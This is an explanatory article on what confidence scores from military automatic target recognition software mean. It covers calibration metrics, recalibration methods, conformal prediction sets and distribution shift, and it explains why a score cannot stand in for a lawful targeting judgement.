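# Confidence scores in automatic target recognition: what a figure like 89.7 percent means and how to validate it

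## How a target recognition system produces a percentage

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects in sensor data and labels them as types of military target, such as tanks, missile launchers or ships. Armed forces want it because their satellites and drones record far more imagery than people can look through. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

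Most current recognisers give each label a confidence score between 0 and 1, which a screen may show as a percentage. In an invented example, an operator might see a box round a vehicle labelled "tank, 89.7%". The natural reading is that the vehicle has an 89.7 percent chance of being a tank, which is sometimes about right, depending on how the software computes the score and what data its developers used. Even a sound probability of "tank" covers little of what a commander needs to know before an attack.

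### From the sensor to the screen

A tank standing at the edge of a wood looks very different in images from three kinds of sensor. An optical camera records the light the tank reflects, and needs daylight and clear air. An infrared camera records heat, so it works at night, and a running engine shows up brightly. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that other parts of the vehicle may match the temperature of the ground and fade into it. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwaves and builds a picture from the echoes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says it works in nearly all weather and light, but its pictures are grainy and geometrically distorted, and people find them hard to interpret.

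The system next looks for candidate targets. Zhou and colleagues describe a design that Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, proposed for radar images in 1993. A quick first pass discards background and keeps regions that might contain a target. A closer pass removes clutter, which is anything that only resembles a target, and a final stage assigns a type to whatever remains. Newer systems often merge these stages in a convolutional neural network, which passes small learned filters across the image to find patterns typical of each class. Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, used such a network to steer a simulated gun turret. For each detection, the network produced a rectangle around the object, a class label and a score. In either design, a vehicle that the software misses at the start gets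 no score, so high percentages on the screen don't show how many vehicles it missed.

A recogniser can only choose a label from a fixed list. *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US Army War College, includes an invented example of a model card, a one-page summary of what a recogniser can do. The system it describes sorts tracked vehicles into six classes, from main battle tanks to mine-clearing vehicles. A bulldozer also runs on tracks but is not in any of the six classes, so the system has no correct label for it.

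Developers teach the network these classes with images in which people have marked and named the objects. The marks stand for ground truth, which is what each object really was, established independently of the recogniser. In a field trial, that can mean putting a satellite-navigation transponder on every vehicle. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that the transponder gives only a location, so someone must still work out which pixels belong to a tank when a bush or netting covers part of it. The chapter concludes that this "image truth" is really expert opinion. It also defines operating conditions broadly, as everything that might affect how well a recogniser performs, including the sensor and its viewing angle, the weather and background, damage to the target, a tree line, and the software's settings.

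Before displaying results, the software drops any detection that scores below a minimum, called the threshold. Suppliers set different thresholds. The default in ImpleoTV's *Object detection*, a manual for video software, is 0.25. According to the manual, a higher setting reduces false positives but may miss weak or partly visible targets. The satellite company Planet reports scores from 0.3 upwards, and the imaginary recogniser on Pfaff and colleagues' card gives no label below 45 percent. Our tank, at 89.7 percent, would pass all three thresholds, while a half-hidden tank at 28 percent would pass only ImpleoTV's.

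A person then reviews the detection and accepts or rejects the label, at least in the systems that armies describe publicly. The reviewer may see a poorer picture than the software processed. In an example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the recogniser receives 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, while the human sees 30 frames a second at 8 bits. Designation, the decision to mark the recognised object for attack, comes later and draws on much more than the image.

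### From raw outputs to 89.7 percent

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw number per class. These numbers have no natural scale and can be negative. To turn them into shares of a whole, developers commonly use a function called softmax. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by the sum of them all:

score for a class = e^(raw output for that class) ÷ sum of e^(raw output) over all classes

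A recogniser might have three classes: tank, armoured personnel carrier and truck. The raw outputs below are made up to give the running example.

| Class | Raw output | e to that power | Score | Score if every raw output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 5.0 | 148.4 | 89.7% | 99.0% |
| Personnel carrier | 2.7 | 14.9 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Truck | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.3% | 0.02% |

The formula turns any three numbers, even random ones, into positive scores that add up to 100 percent. The scores look like probabilities because the probabilities of a complete list of exclusive possibilities also add up to 100 percent, but this is no evidence that the scores match how often the labels are right.

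The last column gives an example. If a network's raw outputs were all twice as large for every image, it would rank the classes in the same order, so it would give the same labels and make the same errors. Yet it would show 99.0 percent where it showed 89.7 before, and with outputs half as large it would show 69.5. At most one of those three figures can match the share of such labels that prove correct, and only a comparison with known outcomes can show which, if any, does. Agreement between scores and outcomes is called calibration.

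Softmax also discards the absolute size of the raw outputs, because only the differences between them affect the scores. Subtracting 5 from all three would leave the scores unchanged. An object that fits "tank" very well can therefore get the same 89.7 percent as one that fits nothing on the list but fits "tank" least badly. Softmax has to divide 100 percent among the listed classes, even when the object is a bulldozer. Suppose the developers had added a fourth class, "other vehicle", and its raw output for this image was 4.0. With the other three outputs unchanged, the tank score would fall to 67.4 percent.

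*Definitions and Performance Measures* accepts a tank score of 0.8 as a probability estimate, but only "with certain restrictions". The scores at a given level of detail must sum to 1, which the arithmetic ensures. Such estimates also often assume that all the classes are equally common, which is false on a road full of trucks. For the results to be statistically justifiable, the training images and the new images must be random samples from the same population. An army at war can seldom guarantee either equally common classes or matching samples.

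Unlike programs that classify an object someone has already found, detectors must also find the object, which complicates the score. Karlson and colleagues describe the confidence score as covering both whether the object is a relevant target and whether it lies within the box. Some detectors multiply two numbers, one for the presence of any object and one for its type. A presence score of 0.92 times a tank score of 0.975 gives 0.897, and so does a presence score of 0.975 times a tank score of 0.92. In the first case, most of the doubt is about whether anything is there (it might be a shadow), and in the second it is about what kind of vehicle it is. A reviewer would want to check different things in each case but can't tell from the single figure which case applies. Other detectors treat "background" as one more class, or score every class separately, so that the numbers need not add up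 to 100. A score of 89.7 percent can therefore represent different quantities in two products.

### What the figure is mistaken for

Suppliers encourage customers to read the score as a probability. Planet's *Interpreting the score in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds*, for example, says that the score indicates how likely a detection is to be a true positive. That may be true of Planet's product if someone has checked the scores against outcomes. Four other readings are wrong even for a score that has been checked this way.

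People easily confuse a confidence score with the system's accuracy, which is the share of labels that were correct over a whole test. A recogniser that is right nine times in ten can still give one vehicle a score of 99 percent and the next 46. Accuracy also depends heavily on what was in the test. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a set of 90 tanks and 10 self-propelled guns. A program that calls everything a tank is 90 percent accurate, and so is one that correctly identifies all 10 guns and 80 of the tanks, but only the second is useful for finding guns. Testers may also agree to excuse some misses. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the examples of targets that are mostly obscured, under camouflage netting or impossible to make out by eye, which are the kinds an enemy will try to present.

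The score also differs from a confidence interval, which is a range that expresses how far a measurement might be off. A test with 26 correct labels out of 29 and a test with 897 out of 1,000 both yield an accuracy of 89.7 percent. By Wilson's method, a standard one, the 95 percent interval runs from about 74 to 96 percent for the small test and from about 88 to 91 percent for the large one. A score alone includes no such range, and its decimal place suggests a precision that nobody may have established. Some methods do include uncertainty in the output. Speakers at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) discussed prediction sets, which are lists of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. For our vehicle, the set might be "tank or personnel carrier", which is less specific than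 a single label but arguably more useful.

A recogniser's confidence is also easy to confuse with an intelligence analyst's "high confidence". In American intelligence writing, that phrase describes how good the sources and reasoning behind a judgement are. Analysts keep this separate from how likely the thing is, so they can have high confidence that the odds are even. A recogniser's score usually comes from one image or a run of frames, with no second source and no consideration of deception. The card in *Trusting AI* translates scores into words, and anything from 80 to 94.9 percent becomes "very likely", so our tank would be reported in words that sound like an analyst's assessment. The card does specify that its scores are calibrated to performance. Without that condition, the wording would make an unchecked number sound like a considered judgement.

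The most serious mistake is to read the score as the probability that an attack would be lawful. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker must judge whether the object is a military objective, how much civilian harm to expect, and whether that harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The three-class network outputs none of these judgments. Even if it correctly identified a tank with a score of 100 percent, an attack could still cause excessive civilian harm, for example if the tank were parked against a hospital wall.

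### Recognising a vehicle and designating it

A correct "truck" label identifies the type of vehicle, but not whose it is, what it is carrying or who is in it. An army lorry full of shells and a requisitioned one full of flour can look the same from above. *Definitions and Performance Measures* raises a related problem for scoring: if a military truck counts as a target, is detecting its civilian equivalent a success or a false alarm? Testers have to agree on the answer before the trial begins, and their choice affects every percentage that follows.

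Civilians do not drive tanks, but labelling a vehicle as a tank still does not show which side owns it. The same chapter gives the example of an enemy T-72 and a NATO T-72, which a list of vehicle types cannot tell apart. Pfaff and colleagues' card states that its recogniser is not trained to distinguish friendly tracked vehicles from hostile ones. Where only one side fields a given type, the label is strong evidence of the owner, but that inference depends on the analyst's knowledge of who owns what, which is not part of the score.

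A high score for "tank" also doesn't indicate whether the tank still works. iHLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype* reports that in the US Army exercise Ivy Sting 2, models trained on derelict vehicles at a firing range identified those vehicles as tanks and generated fire orders. That is sensible in a drill, but on a real battlefield, shooting at a wreck wastes ammunition and gives away the gun's position.

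Armies separate the two steps in their procedures. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practises targeting. The sequence it lists starts with finding, identifying and locating potential targets, followed by "filtering down to the lawful valid targets", ranking them, assigning them to firing units and firing. A confidence score is part of the identification step, and every later step needs other information.

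The corps does this work in the Maven Smart System, the best-documented American example. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) recounts that Project Maven began in 2017, when drones were producing video faster than analysts could process it, and that its core function was object detection. According to CSIS, "Maven" now refers to a wider Pentagon programme that includes target recognition models, while the Smart System is the software platform that displays their output alongside many other feeds. CSIS credits the platform with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

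The screen shows a yellow box round each potential target in satellite or drone imagery, and blue outlines round friendly forces and no-strike zones such as schools and hospitals, according to *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a summary of press reporting. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer with the corps, described the workflow in 2023 in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. After a satellite pass, the models process the image and send their detections live to the whole staff. Analysts accept or reject them. Staff then vet and validate the targets against lists and standards that the commander has approved, rank them, and can send them to the artillery's fire-control system. CSIS adds that a user can use one interface to select a detected target, compare the available weapons by distance and time to strike,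 and order the strike. Thus rules and roles, much more than the interface, separate recognising a target from designating it. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds.

Neither CSIS nor Chabrier-Montijo mentions a percentage beside the yellow box. Reviewers may see one, or the score may only determine which boxes appear. In the second case, a detection just above the threshold would look the same to a reviewer as one at 99 percent.

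## When a score can be read as a probability

A recogniser's scores work as probabilities if, among all the labels that receive a given score, the share that prove correct equals that score. In symbols:

P(label is correct | score = s) = s, for every score s

The vertical bar means "given that". *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) uses this definition and specifies that the probability is over the distribution of the data, meaning the whole mix of images from which the test cases come. A recogniser is therefore calibrated for a particular population of images, and the same software can become miscalibrated when the images change.

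If a recogniser is calibrated, about 897 of every 1,000 labels scored 0.897 are correct and about 103 are wrong. The exact number varies by chance, and if the errors are independent, 95 in 100 such batches would contain between 84 and 122 wrong labels. Errors in the field are often not independent, because ten identical vehicles parked in the same light may all get the same wrong label.

The score can't help find the 103 errors, since all 1,000 labels carry the same figure. A single outcome also can't prove a score right or wrong. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, quote the UK Met Office's explanation that a dry day does not make an 80 percent forecast of rain wrong, but that over a long run of days with that forecast it should rain on about 80 percent of them. Similarly, one truck labelled "tank, 89.7%" is compatible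 with perfect calibration, but a hundred such errors in a batch of 400 are not.

The definition above covers only the top label and pools all the classes, so errors in one class can cancel errors in another. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 labels are "tank" and 500 are "truck", with 410 of the tank labels and 487 of the truck labels correct. The total is 897, so the recogniser meets the definition, even though its tank labels are right only 82 percent of the time. Class-wise calibration is a stricter standard that rules this out by checking the scores for each class separately.

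Full calibration is stricter still and requires the whole list of scores to match the outcomes. The vehicle in the running example scored 89.7 percent for tank, 9.0 for personnel carrier and 1.3 for truck. Under full calibration, 1,000 vehicles with those scores would include about 90 personnel carriers and 13 trucks. The top-label definition could still be met if all 103 errors were trucks, some of them civilian. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a survey from the British defence company QinetiQ, that full calibration could matter in safety-critical work, where an unlikely outcome may have severe consequences. It is also very hard to test, because there are so many possible combinations of scores that most would have few or no test cases. Most published work measures only top-label calibration.

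### Comparing scores with outcomes

Testing calibration requires a set of detections with known ground truth. Detections rarely have exactly the same score, so testers group those with similar scores into bins. They then compare the mean score in each bin with the share of its labels that were correct. In the invented test below, a recogniser produced 1,000 detections.

| Mean score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
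|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5.0 points |
| 0.78 | 300 | 204 | 68% | 10.0 points |
| 0.897 | 400 | 300 | 75% | 14.7 points |
| 0.98 | 100 | 93 | 93% | 5.0 points |

A reliability diagram shows the same comparison as a graph, with the mean score of each bin on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here all four lie below it because the labels were right less often than their scores implied, which is usually called overconfidence. The technique comes from meteorology, and Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. On the 15 occasions when the forecaster gave a 40 to 49 percent chance of rain, it rained 8 times, or 53 percent of the time. That point lies above the diagonal because the forecast was too low.

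To reduce the diagram to one number, testers commonly use the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of detections in it:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n ÷ N) × |share correct − mean score|

Here n is the number of detections in the bin and N is the total. For the invented test, the sum is 0.2 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 10.0 + 0.4 × 14.7 + 0.1 × 5.0, or about 10.4 percentage points.

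For an operator who sees "tank, 89.7%" on a screen, the third row of the table matters more than the average. Labels with that score were right 75 percent of the time. An operator who read the score as a probability would expect about 41 errors among the 400 labels, but there were 100. Chance can't explain the difference, because if the scores were calibrated and the errors independent, the count would seldom differ from 41 by more than 12. Some testers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between score and accuracy (14.7 points here). Lane suggests that this measure may suit safety-critical applications, where the worst case matters most, but warns that it can vary widely when a bin holds few cases.

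Testers of a detector must also decide what counts as correct, because the software draws a box around each object as well as naming it. According to Lane, the usual method is to divide the area where the drawn box and the true box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover together. A detection commonly counts as correct if the result exceeds 0.5. Raising that threshold to 0.75 would turn some correct detections into errors, which would change the detector's measured calibration even though its scores stayed the same.

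### Why a low calibration error is not enough

The invented recogniser was right 707 times in 1,000. Its developers could reduce the calibration error on this test to zero by replacing every score with 70.7 percent. This would satisfy the definition, since 70.7 percent of the labels with that score are correct. But the score would be almost useless because it would no longer distinguish doubtful detections from sound ones.

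An analyst with time to recheck 200 of the 1,000 detections would find 90 errors by checking those with the lowest original scores. If every label had the same score of 70.7 percent, the analyst would have to pick 200 at random and would find about 59 errors. The original scores were too high throughout, but their order helped identify likely errors, and a uniform score loses that information.

The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, takes account of both properties. For each detection, testers subtract the outcome y (1 if the label was correct, 0 if it was wrong) from the score s, square the difference, and then average over all detections:

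Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (s − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A label scored 0.897 adds 0.011 to the sum if it is correct and 0.805 if it is wrong, so confident errors are penalized heavily. (Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for every class, while this one considers only the top label.) The average penalty is lowest when the confidence score equals the true probability. For labels that are right 75 percent of the time, reporting 0.75 gives an average penalty of 0.188, and reporting 0.897 gives 0.209. Measures with this property are called proper scoring rules, and developers gain nothing under them by exaggerating confidence.

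If every detection in the invented test carries the mean score of its bin, the Brier score is 0.2087. The recogniser that always displays 70.7 percent gets 0.2072, which is slightly better. That looks like a paradox, and a standard decomposition that Lane describes explains it:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each bin's score and its accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how widely the bins' accuracy spreads around the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct labels, and is 0.2072 for both recognisers. For the original scores, the sum is 0.0124 − 0.0109 + 0.2072 = 0.2087. Sorting good detections from bad lowered the Brier score by 0.0109, but overstated scores raised it by 0.0124. The constant recogniser has zero for both reliability and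 resolution, so its Brier score is 0.2072. If developers replaced the original scores with the observed shares (0.55, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.93), the Brier score would fall to 0.1963, better than the constant recogniser's.

Neither ECE nor the Brier score is sufficient by itself. A recogniser with a low ECE can still be useless, and a good recogniser may have a mediocre Brier score only because its scores need adjusting. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting calibration error together with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

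The choice of bins is a further reason for caution about any published ECE. Take another invented recogniser, with 500 labels scored 0.60, of which 70 percent are correct, and 500 scored 0.90, of which 80 percent are correct. With two bins, each gap is 10 points and so is the ECE. With a single bin, the mean score is 0.75, the share correct is 75 percent, and the ECE is zero. The underconfident half has cancelled the overconfident half. (Merging bins would not flatter the recogniser in the table, because all its gaps run in the same direction.)

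Very narrow bins distort the result the other way. In the extreme case, every detection has its own bin, where the share correct can only be 0 or 100 percent. A perfectly calibrated recogniser that scored every label 0.897 would then show a calibration error of about 18.5 percentage points. Lane reports that the ECE for a recogniser of fixed quality tends to fall as the test set grows, so it is unsafe to compare products tested on different numbers of images.

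Testers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins, mostly out of habit, though Lane cites an experiment with 5,000 cases in which 14 worked best. They can also choose bins of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9, or bins that each contain the same number of detections. Equal-width bins can be nearly empty. Bins with equal numbers of detections avoid this problem and give less biased estimates, but some are very wide and hide differences within them. Because of these choices, two laboratories could test the same recogniser on the same images and publish different calibration errors.

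Missed vehicles get no score, so a detector could find only 50 of 100 tanks and still have an ECE of zero if its scores for those 50 were perfectly calibrated. Lane describes one proposed remedy, which counts each miss as a false detection with a score of 1, so the 50 missed tanks would greatly increase the measured error. This measure is new and less common than ECE, so a buyer who sees a low calibration error for a detector should also ask how many targets it missed.

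### Adjusting the scores after training

Developers can usually correct a network's scores without rebuilding it. They fit a formula that converts the old scores into better ones, which is known as recalibration. They need to fit it on labelled images that the network was not trained on, because networks can partly memorise their training images, and scores that look justified on those images may be much too high on new ones.

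Temperature scaling is the simplest widely used method. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that this one-number correction worked surprisingly well on most of the datasets they tried. (The diagnosis has aged somewhat. Lane cites later work in which newer designs, especially those that do not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated.) The method divides every raw output by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns the outputs into scores:

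new score for a class = e^(raw output for that class ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(raw output ÷ T) over all classes

A temperature T above 1 shrinks the differences between the raw outputs, which lowers the top score, while a T below 1 raises it. Developers choose T by trying values on the labelled images and keeping the one with the smallest log-loss, the average of −log(score given to the true class).

With only two classes, the formula reduces to dividing the log-odds by T. A score of 0.897 has odds of 0.897 ÷ 0.103, or about 8.71, whose natural logarithm is 2.164. Dividing by a temperature of 2 gives 1.082. Since e^1.082 is about 2.95, the new score is 2.95 ÷ (1 + 2.95), or 0.747, very close to the 75 percent in the invented test. Halving the raw outputs in the earlier three-class example gave a lower figure, 69.5 percent, because the share that the tank loses is split between two other classes instead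 of going to one.

Treating each label as a two-class problem, "correct" or "incorrect", extends the same correction to the whole table. At a temperature of 2, 0.60 becomes 0.551, 0.78 becomes 0.653 and 0.98 becomes 0.875. The ECE drops from 10.4 points to about 1.5. (Minimising the log-loss would give a temperature of about 1.8, with nearly the same remaining error.) No single temperature fits all four bins exactly, and a temperature of 2 leaves the highest bin underconfident, with a score of 87.5 percent for labels that were right 93 percent of the time.

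Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so it changes no labels and doesn't affect accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The recogniser still makes the same 293 errors in 1,000, including labelling the same trucks as tanks. However, any downstream threshold may need to change. In the two-class case, a rule that forwarded labels scored above 0.85 would need a threshold of about 0.70 to forward the same ones. If the threshold stayed at 0.85, the recalibrated score of 0.747 would fall below it, and 400 detections would no longer reach the analysts' queue.

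*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* argues that the standard way of fitting the temperature usually leaves scores too high. Log-loss rewards a high score for the true class, so when the top label is wrong, the fitting lowers that label's score only indirectly, by raising the score of the true class. The paper instead proposes fitting the temperature to the yes-or-no question of whether the prediction is correct, which penalises a confident wrong label directly.

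Platt scaling, an older method, fits the slope and offset of an S-shaped curve. In the two-class case, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with the offset fixed at zero. The offset helps when a recogniser favours one answer regardless of the image. Silva Filho and colleagues warn against applying the curve directly to ordinary scores, because its shape pushes them away from the middle and so can't correct overconfidence. In their tests with a small neural network, doing so made calibration worse in several ranges of scores. Converting the scores to log-odds first avoids the problem.

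Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions. It fits any curve that never falls as the score rises, and merges neighbouring groups wherever the data would make it fall. In the invented test, the share correct already rises from bin to bin, so the method would replace 0.897 with 0.75 and the other scores with 0.55, 0.68 and 0.93. With few labelled cases, the curve follows chance patterns in the sample. The method can also give different old scores the same new one, which loses some of the sorting. It can return exactly 0 or 1 at the ends, so developers often cap it. Its calibration error would be zero here on the images used to fit it, but that is no evidence about other images, so a fair test needs a fresh set.

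### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction builds prediction sets like the one described earlier, rather than correcting the score on one label. It guarantees coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), and interest has surged over roughly the past decade. At the National Academies workshop on justified confidence, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania described it to an Army audience as an add-on to existing models.

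The procedure needs a measure of how badly a label fits an image, called its misfit here. A simple choice is 1 minus the score, so in the running example "tank" has a misfit of 0.103, "personnel carrier" 0.910 and "truck" 0.987. Developers take a labelled set that the network has not trained on, say 999 images, and compute the misfit of the true label for each. They sort the results from smallest to largest and, for a 90 percent guarantee, use the 900th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.93, the set for any new image contains every label with a misfit of 0.93 or less. For our vehicle, the set is "tank or personnel carrier".

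The guarantee follows from a short argument. Add the new image's true label to the 999, making 1,000 misfits. If the new image is just like the others, its misfit is equally likely to take any place in the order, from first to thousandth. The chance that it falls among the first 900 is therefore 90 percent, and whenever it does, the true label is in the set. *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the general form, in which α is the acceptable rate of failure:

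P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The coverage guarantee doesn't require the scores to be calibrated, or even good. Poor scores make the sets larger, because it takes more labels to reach the same coverage. Raising the coverage also makes them larger. If the 950th misfit were 0.99, the set for a 95 percent guarantee would also include "truck". It would then contain all three classes and give the analyst no information. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows the trade-off on real images. In its tests, three versions of the method reached typical coverage at or near the targets of 80 and 90 percent. Two of them overshot, and with one fine-tuned network they typically returned two or three labels per image. The third came closer to the target and gave smaller sets.

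The argument does require exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new one could be shuffled into any order without changing the probabilities. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) notes that this is a weaker condition than the usual one of independent draws from a single distribution. It is still hard to meet in war. If the 999 calibration images show vehicles on a desert range in summer and the new one shows a vehicle under snow, the new misfit is more likely to fall near the end of the order, and the guarantee no longer applies. A set also cannot include a class missing from the list, such as the bulldozer.

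Even where the condition holds, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. Roth pointed out that a group making up less than 5 percent of cases could have no coverage under a 95 percent guarantee. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 vehicles are ambulances. The sets could omit "ambulance" every time it was the right answer, and the system would still meet its target if the sets included the right answer for 950 of the other 960 vehicles. Developers can calibrate each group separately if they know the groups in advance and have enough examples of each. Groups can also overlap, as when an ambulance is under trees at night. Roth presented an algorithm designed to maintain coverage in all such groups at once.

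*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that when people act only on selected cases, such as the clearest results, coverage among those cases may be much lower than promised. Suppose the prediction sets for 1,000 vehicles have 90 percent coverage, so 900 of them contain the true label. Of the 1,000 sets, 600 might have a single label that is right 84 percent of the time, while the other 400 have several labels and include the true one 99 percent of the time. Staff looking for targets would naturally turn to the 600 single labels, where the error rate is 16 percent instead of the expected 10 percent.

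### Setting a threshold from the costs of error

Once scores are probabilities, decision theory offers a rule for when to act on them. "Acting" might mean showing a box on a screen, sending a drone for a closer look, or something more drastic. Let p be the probability that the label is correct. Acting on a wrong label has some cost, A, and failing to act on a correct one has some cost, B. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of holding back is p × B. Acting is cheaper when

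(1 − p) × A < p × B, which is the same as p > A ÷ (A + B)

If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, an example that Silva Filho and colleagues also give. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.25. ImpleoTV's video software uses 0.25 by default, which is reasonable where a false alarm wastes a few seconds of an analyst's time.

The rule fails if the scores are not calibrated. With a threshold of 0.8, all 400 labels scored 0.897 qualify for action. If that score were accurate, acting on them would produce about 41 errors at 4 units each, for a loss of 165 units, compared with 359 units for holding back. In the invented test, however, 100 of the labels were wrong, so the loss is 400 units for acting and 300 for holding back. Recalibration lowers the score to 0.747, which is below the threshold, so the rule then leads to holding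 back.

The arithmetic works when errors waste only drones or analysts' time. When people may die, the objection is that nobody can set values for A and B. The rule needs both errors on a common scale, on which enough missed missile launchers outweigh one wrongly attacked bus. Many people deny that civilian deaths can be exchanged for military gains at any fixed rate. Even for those who accept some exchange, a fixed ratio has a practical problem. It treats all wrong attacks as equally bad, though a truck mislabelled as a missile launcher may be empty or carrying forty refugees. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to weigh the expected harm of the particular attack, and they can't do that by applying a ratio chosen months earlier for a whole class of vehicles.

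Any threshold implies a ratio between how bad a wrong action is and how bad a missed one is, whether or not anyone has written it down. Acting on everything above 0.897 amounts to treating a wrong action as 8.7 times as bad as a missed one. If commanders refuse to name a figure, an engineer may set one by default while trying to reduce nuisance alarms. This is a good argument for stating the ratio where software decides what to display or forward. It is much weaker for designation, because it doesn't show that a threshold should decide who is attacked.

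In *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Reed, a US Air Force major, proposes that commanders or the Pentagon set in advance a minimum level of certainty for each kind of action, based on how critical it is. In the article's example, a machine updates a catalogue of objects in space. Above 95 percent certainty, it may make the update by itself. Between 75 and 95 percent, it may look for a match in signals intelligence or pass the case to a person. Someone can correct a bad catalogue entry the next day, so rough estimates of the harm from errors are enough here. Reed concedes that there is no single right answer on whether a machine may decide on an action that kills, and offers minimum levels as a way of handling that disagreement, but someone would still have to choose those levels.

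Commanders could avoid assigning a value to lives by using a threshold only as a minimum. For example, no one could rely on a label scored below 0.95, and an attack based on a higher-scoring label would still have to pass every other check. Commanders would need to know whether the minimum applied to the displayed scores or to scores corrected to match the observed accuracy. In the invented test, the 100 detections in the top bin would pass a minimum of 0.95 on displayed scores, although 7 of them were wrong. None of the 1,000 detections would pass on corrected scores.

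## Why a calibrated score can fail in a new place

Suppose developers recalibrate a recogniser until, in a fresh test, labels scored 0.897 are right 89.7 percent of the time. If an army then uses the same software in another theatre of war, the score may be far too high or too low. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, concludes that a classifier is unlikely to stay well calibrated across different distributions.

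Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. It has several causes, and a correction that works for one can be useless for another.

### When targets become rarer

The base rate is the share of examined objects that really are the type of target in question. Tanks might make up half the vehicles in a test set, but perhaps only one in twenty on a supply road far behind the front.

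Suppose the system scores each object only on whether it is a tank. In the test, 87 of every 1,000 tanks and 10 of every 1,000 other objects scored 0.897. Tanks are rarer in the new area, but these two rates still hold because tanks and other objects each look the same as before.

| Base rate | Tanks | Other objects | Tanks scored 0.897 | Others scored 0.897 | Share of these labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
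| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 87 | 10 | 89.7% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 87 | 190 | 31.4% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 99,000 | 87 | 990 | 8.1% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any score:

odds of a tank, given the score = odds of a tank before looking × [P(score | tank) ÷ P(score | not a tank)]

The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often tanks get this score than other objects do. In the test, the odds before looking were even, so the likelihood ratio equals the odds of the score itself, 0.897 ÷ 0.103, or 8.71. Where 5 percent of objects are tanks, the odds before looking are 5 ÷ 95. Multiplying by 8.71 gives odds of 0.458, which is a probability of 31 percent. Where 1 percent are tanks, the same steps give 8 percent. In general:

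new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives an equivalent formula and notes that it is popular in banking, where analysts use it to adjust estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. The formula can raise a probability as well as lower it. Where 80 percent of objects are tanks, a score of 0.897 corresponds to a 97 percent probability that the object is a tank.

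Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change the label. At a corrected score of 31 percent, "not a tank" is the better answer. Under a rule from Silva Filho and colleagues, the original score would have to exceed 0.95 for "tank" to be the more likely answer at a base rate of 5 percent. If a false alarm were also four times as bad as a miss, the threshold on the original score would rise from 0.80 at the original base rate to about 0.987 at 5 percent. According to *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), even the best possible classifier needs a correction when the class proportions change.

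All of this assumes that only the base rate has changed, which statisticians call label shift. Under that assumption, tanks and other objects each get the same spread of scores as in the test. If the test used trucks and the new area is full of excavators, which look more like tanks, then perhaps 30 in 1,000 excavators would score 0.897, compared with 10 in 1,000 trucks. At a base rate of 5 percent, only 13 percent of the tank labels with that score would then be correct.

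Recalibrating on the old data does not help, because half the objects in it are tanks. But developers can reweight that data to imitate a base rate of 5 percent, by counting each tank as 0.1 of a case and each other object as 1.9. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses weights of this kind to estimate the calibration error in a new place where nobody has checked any outcomes.

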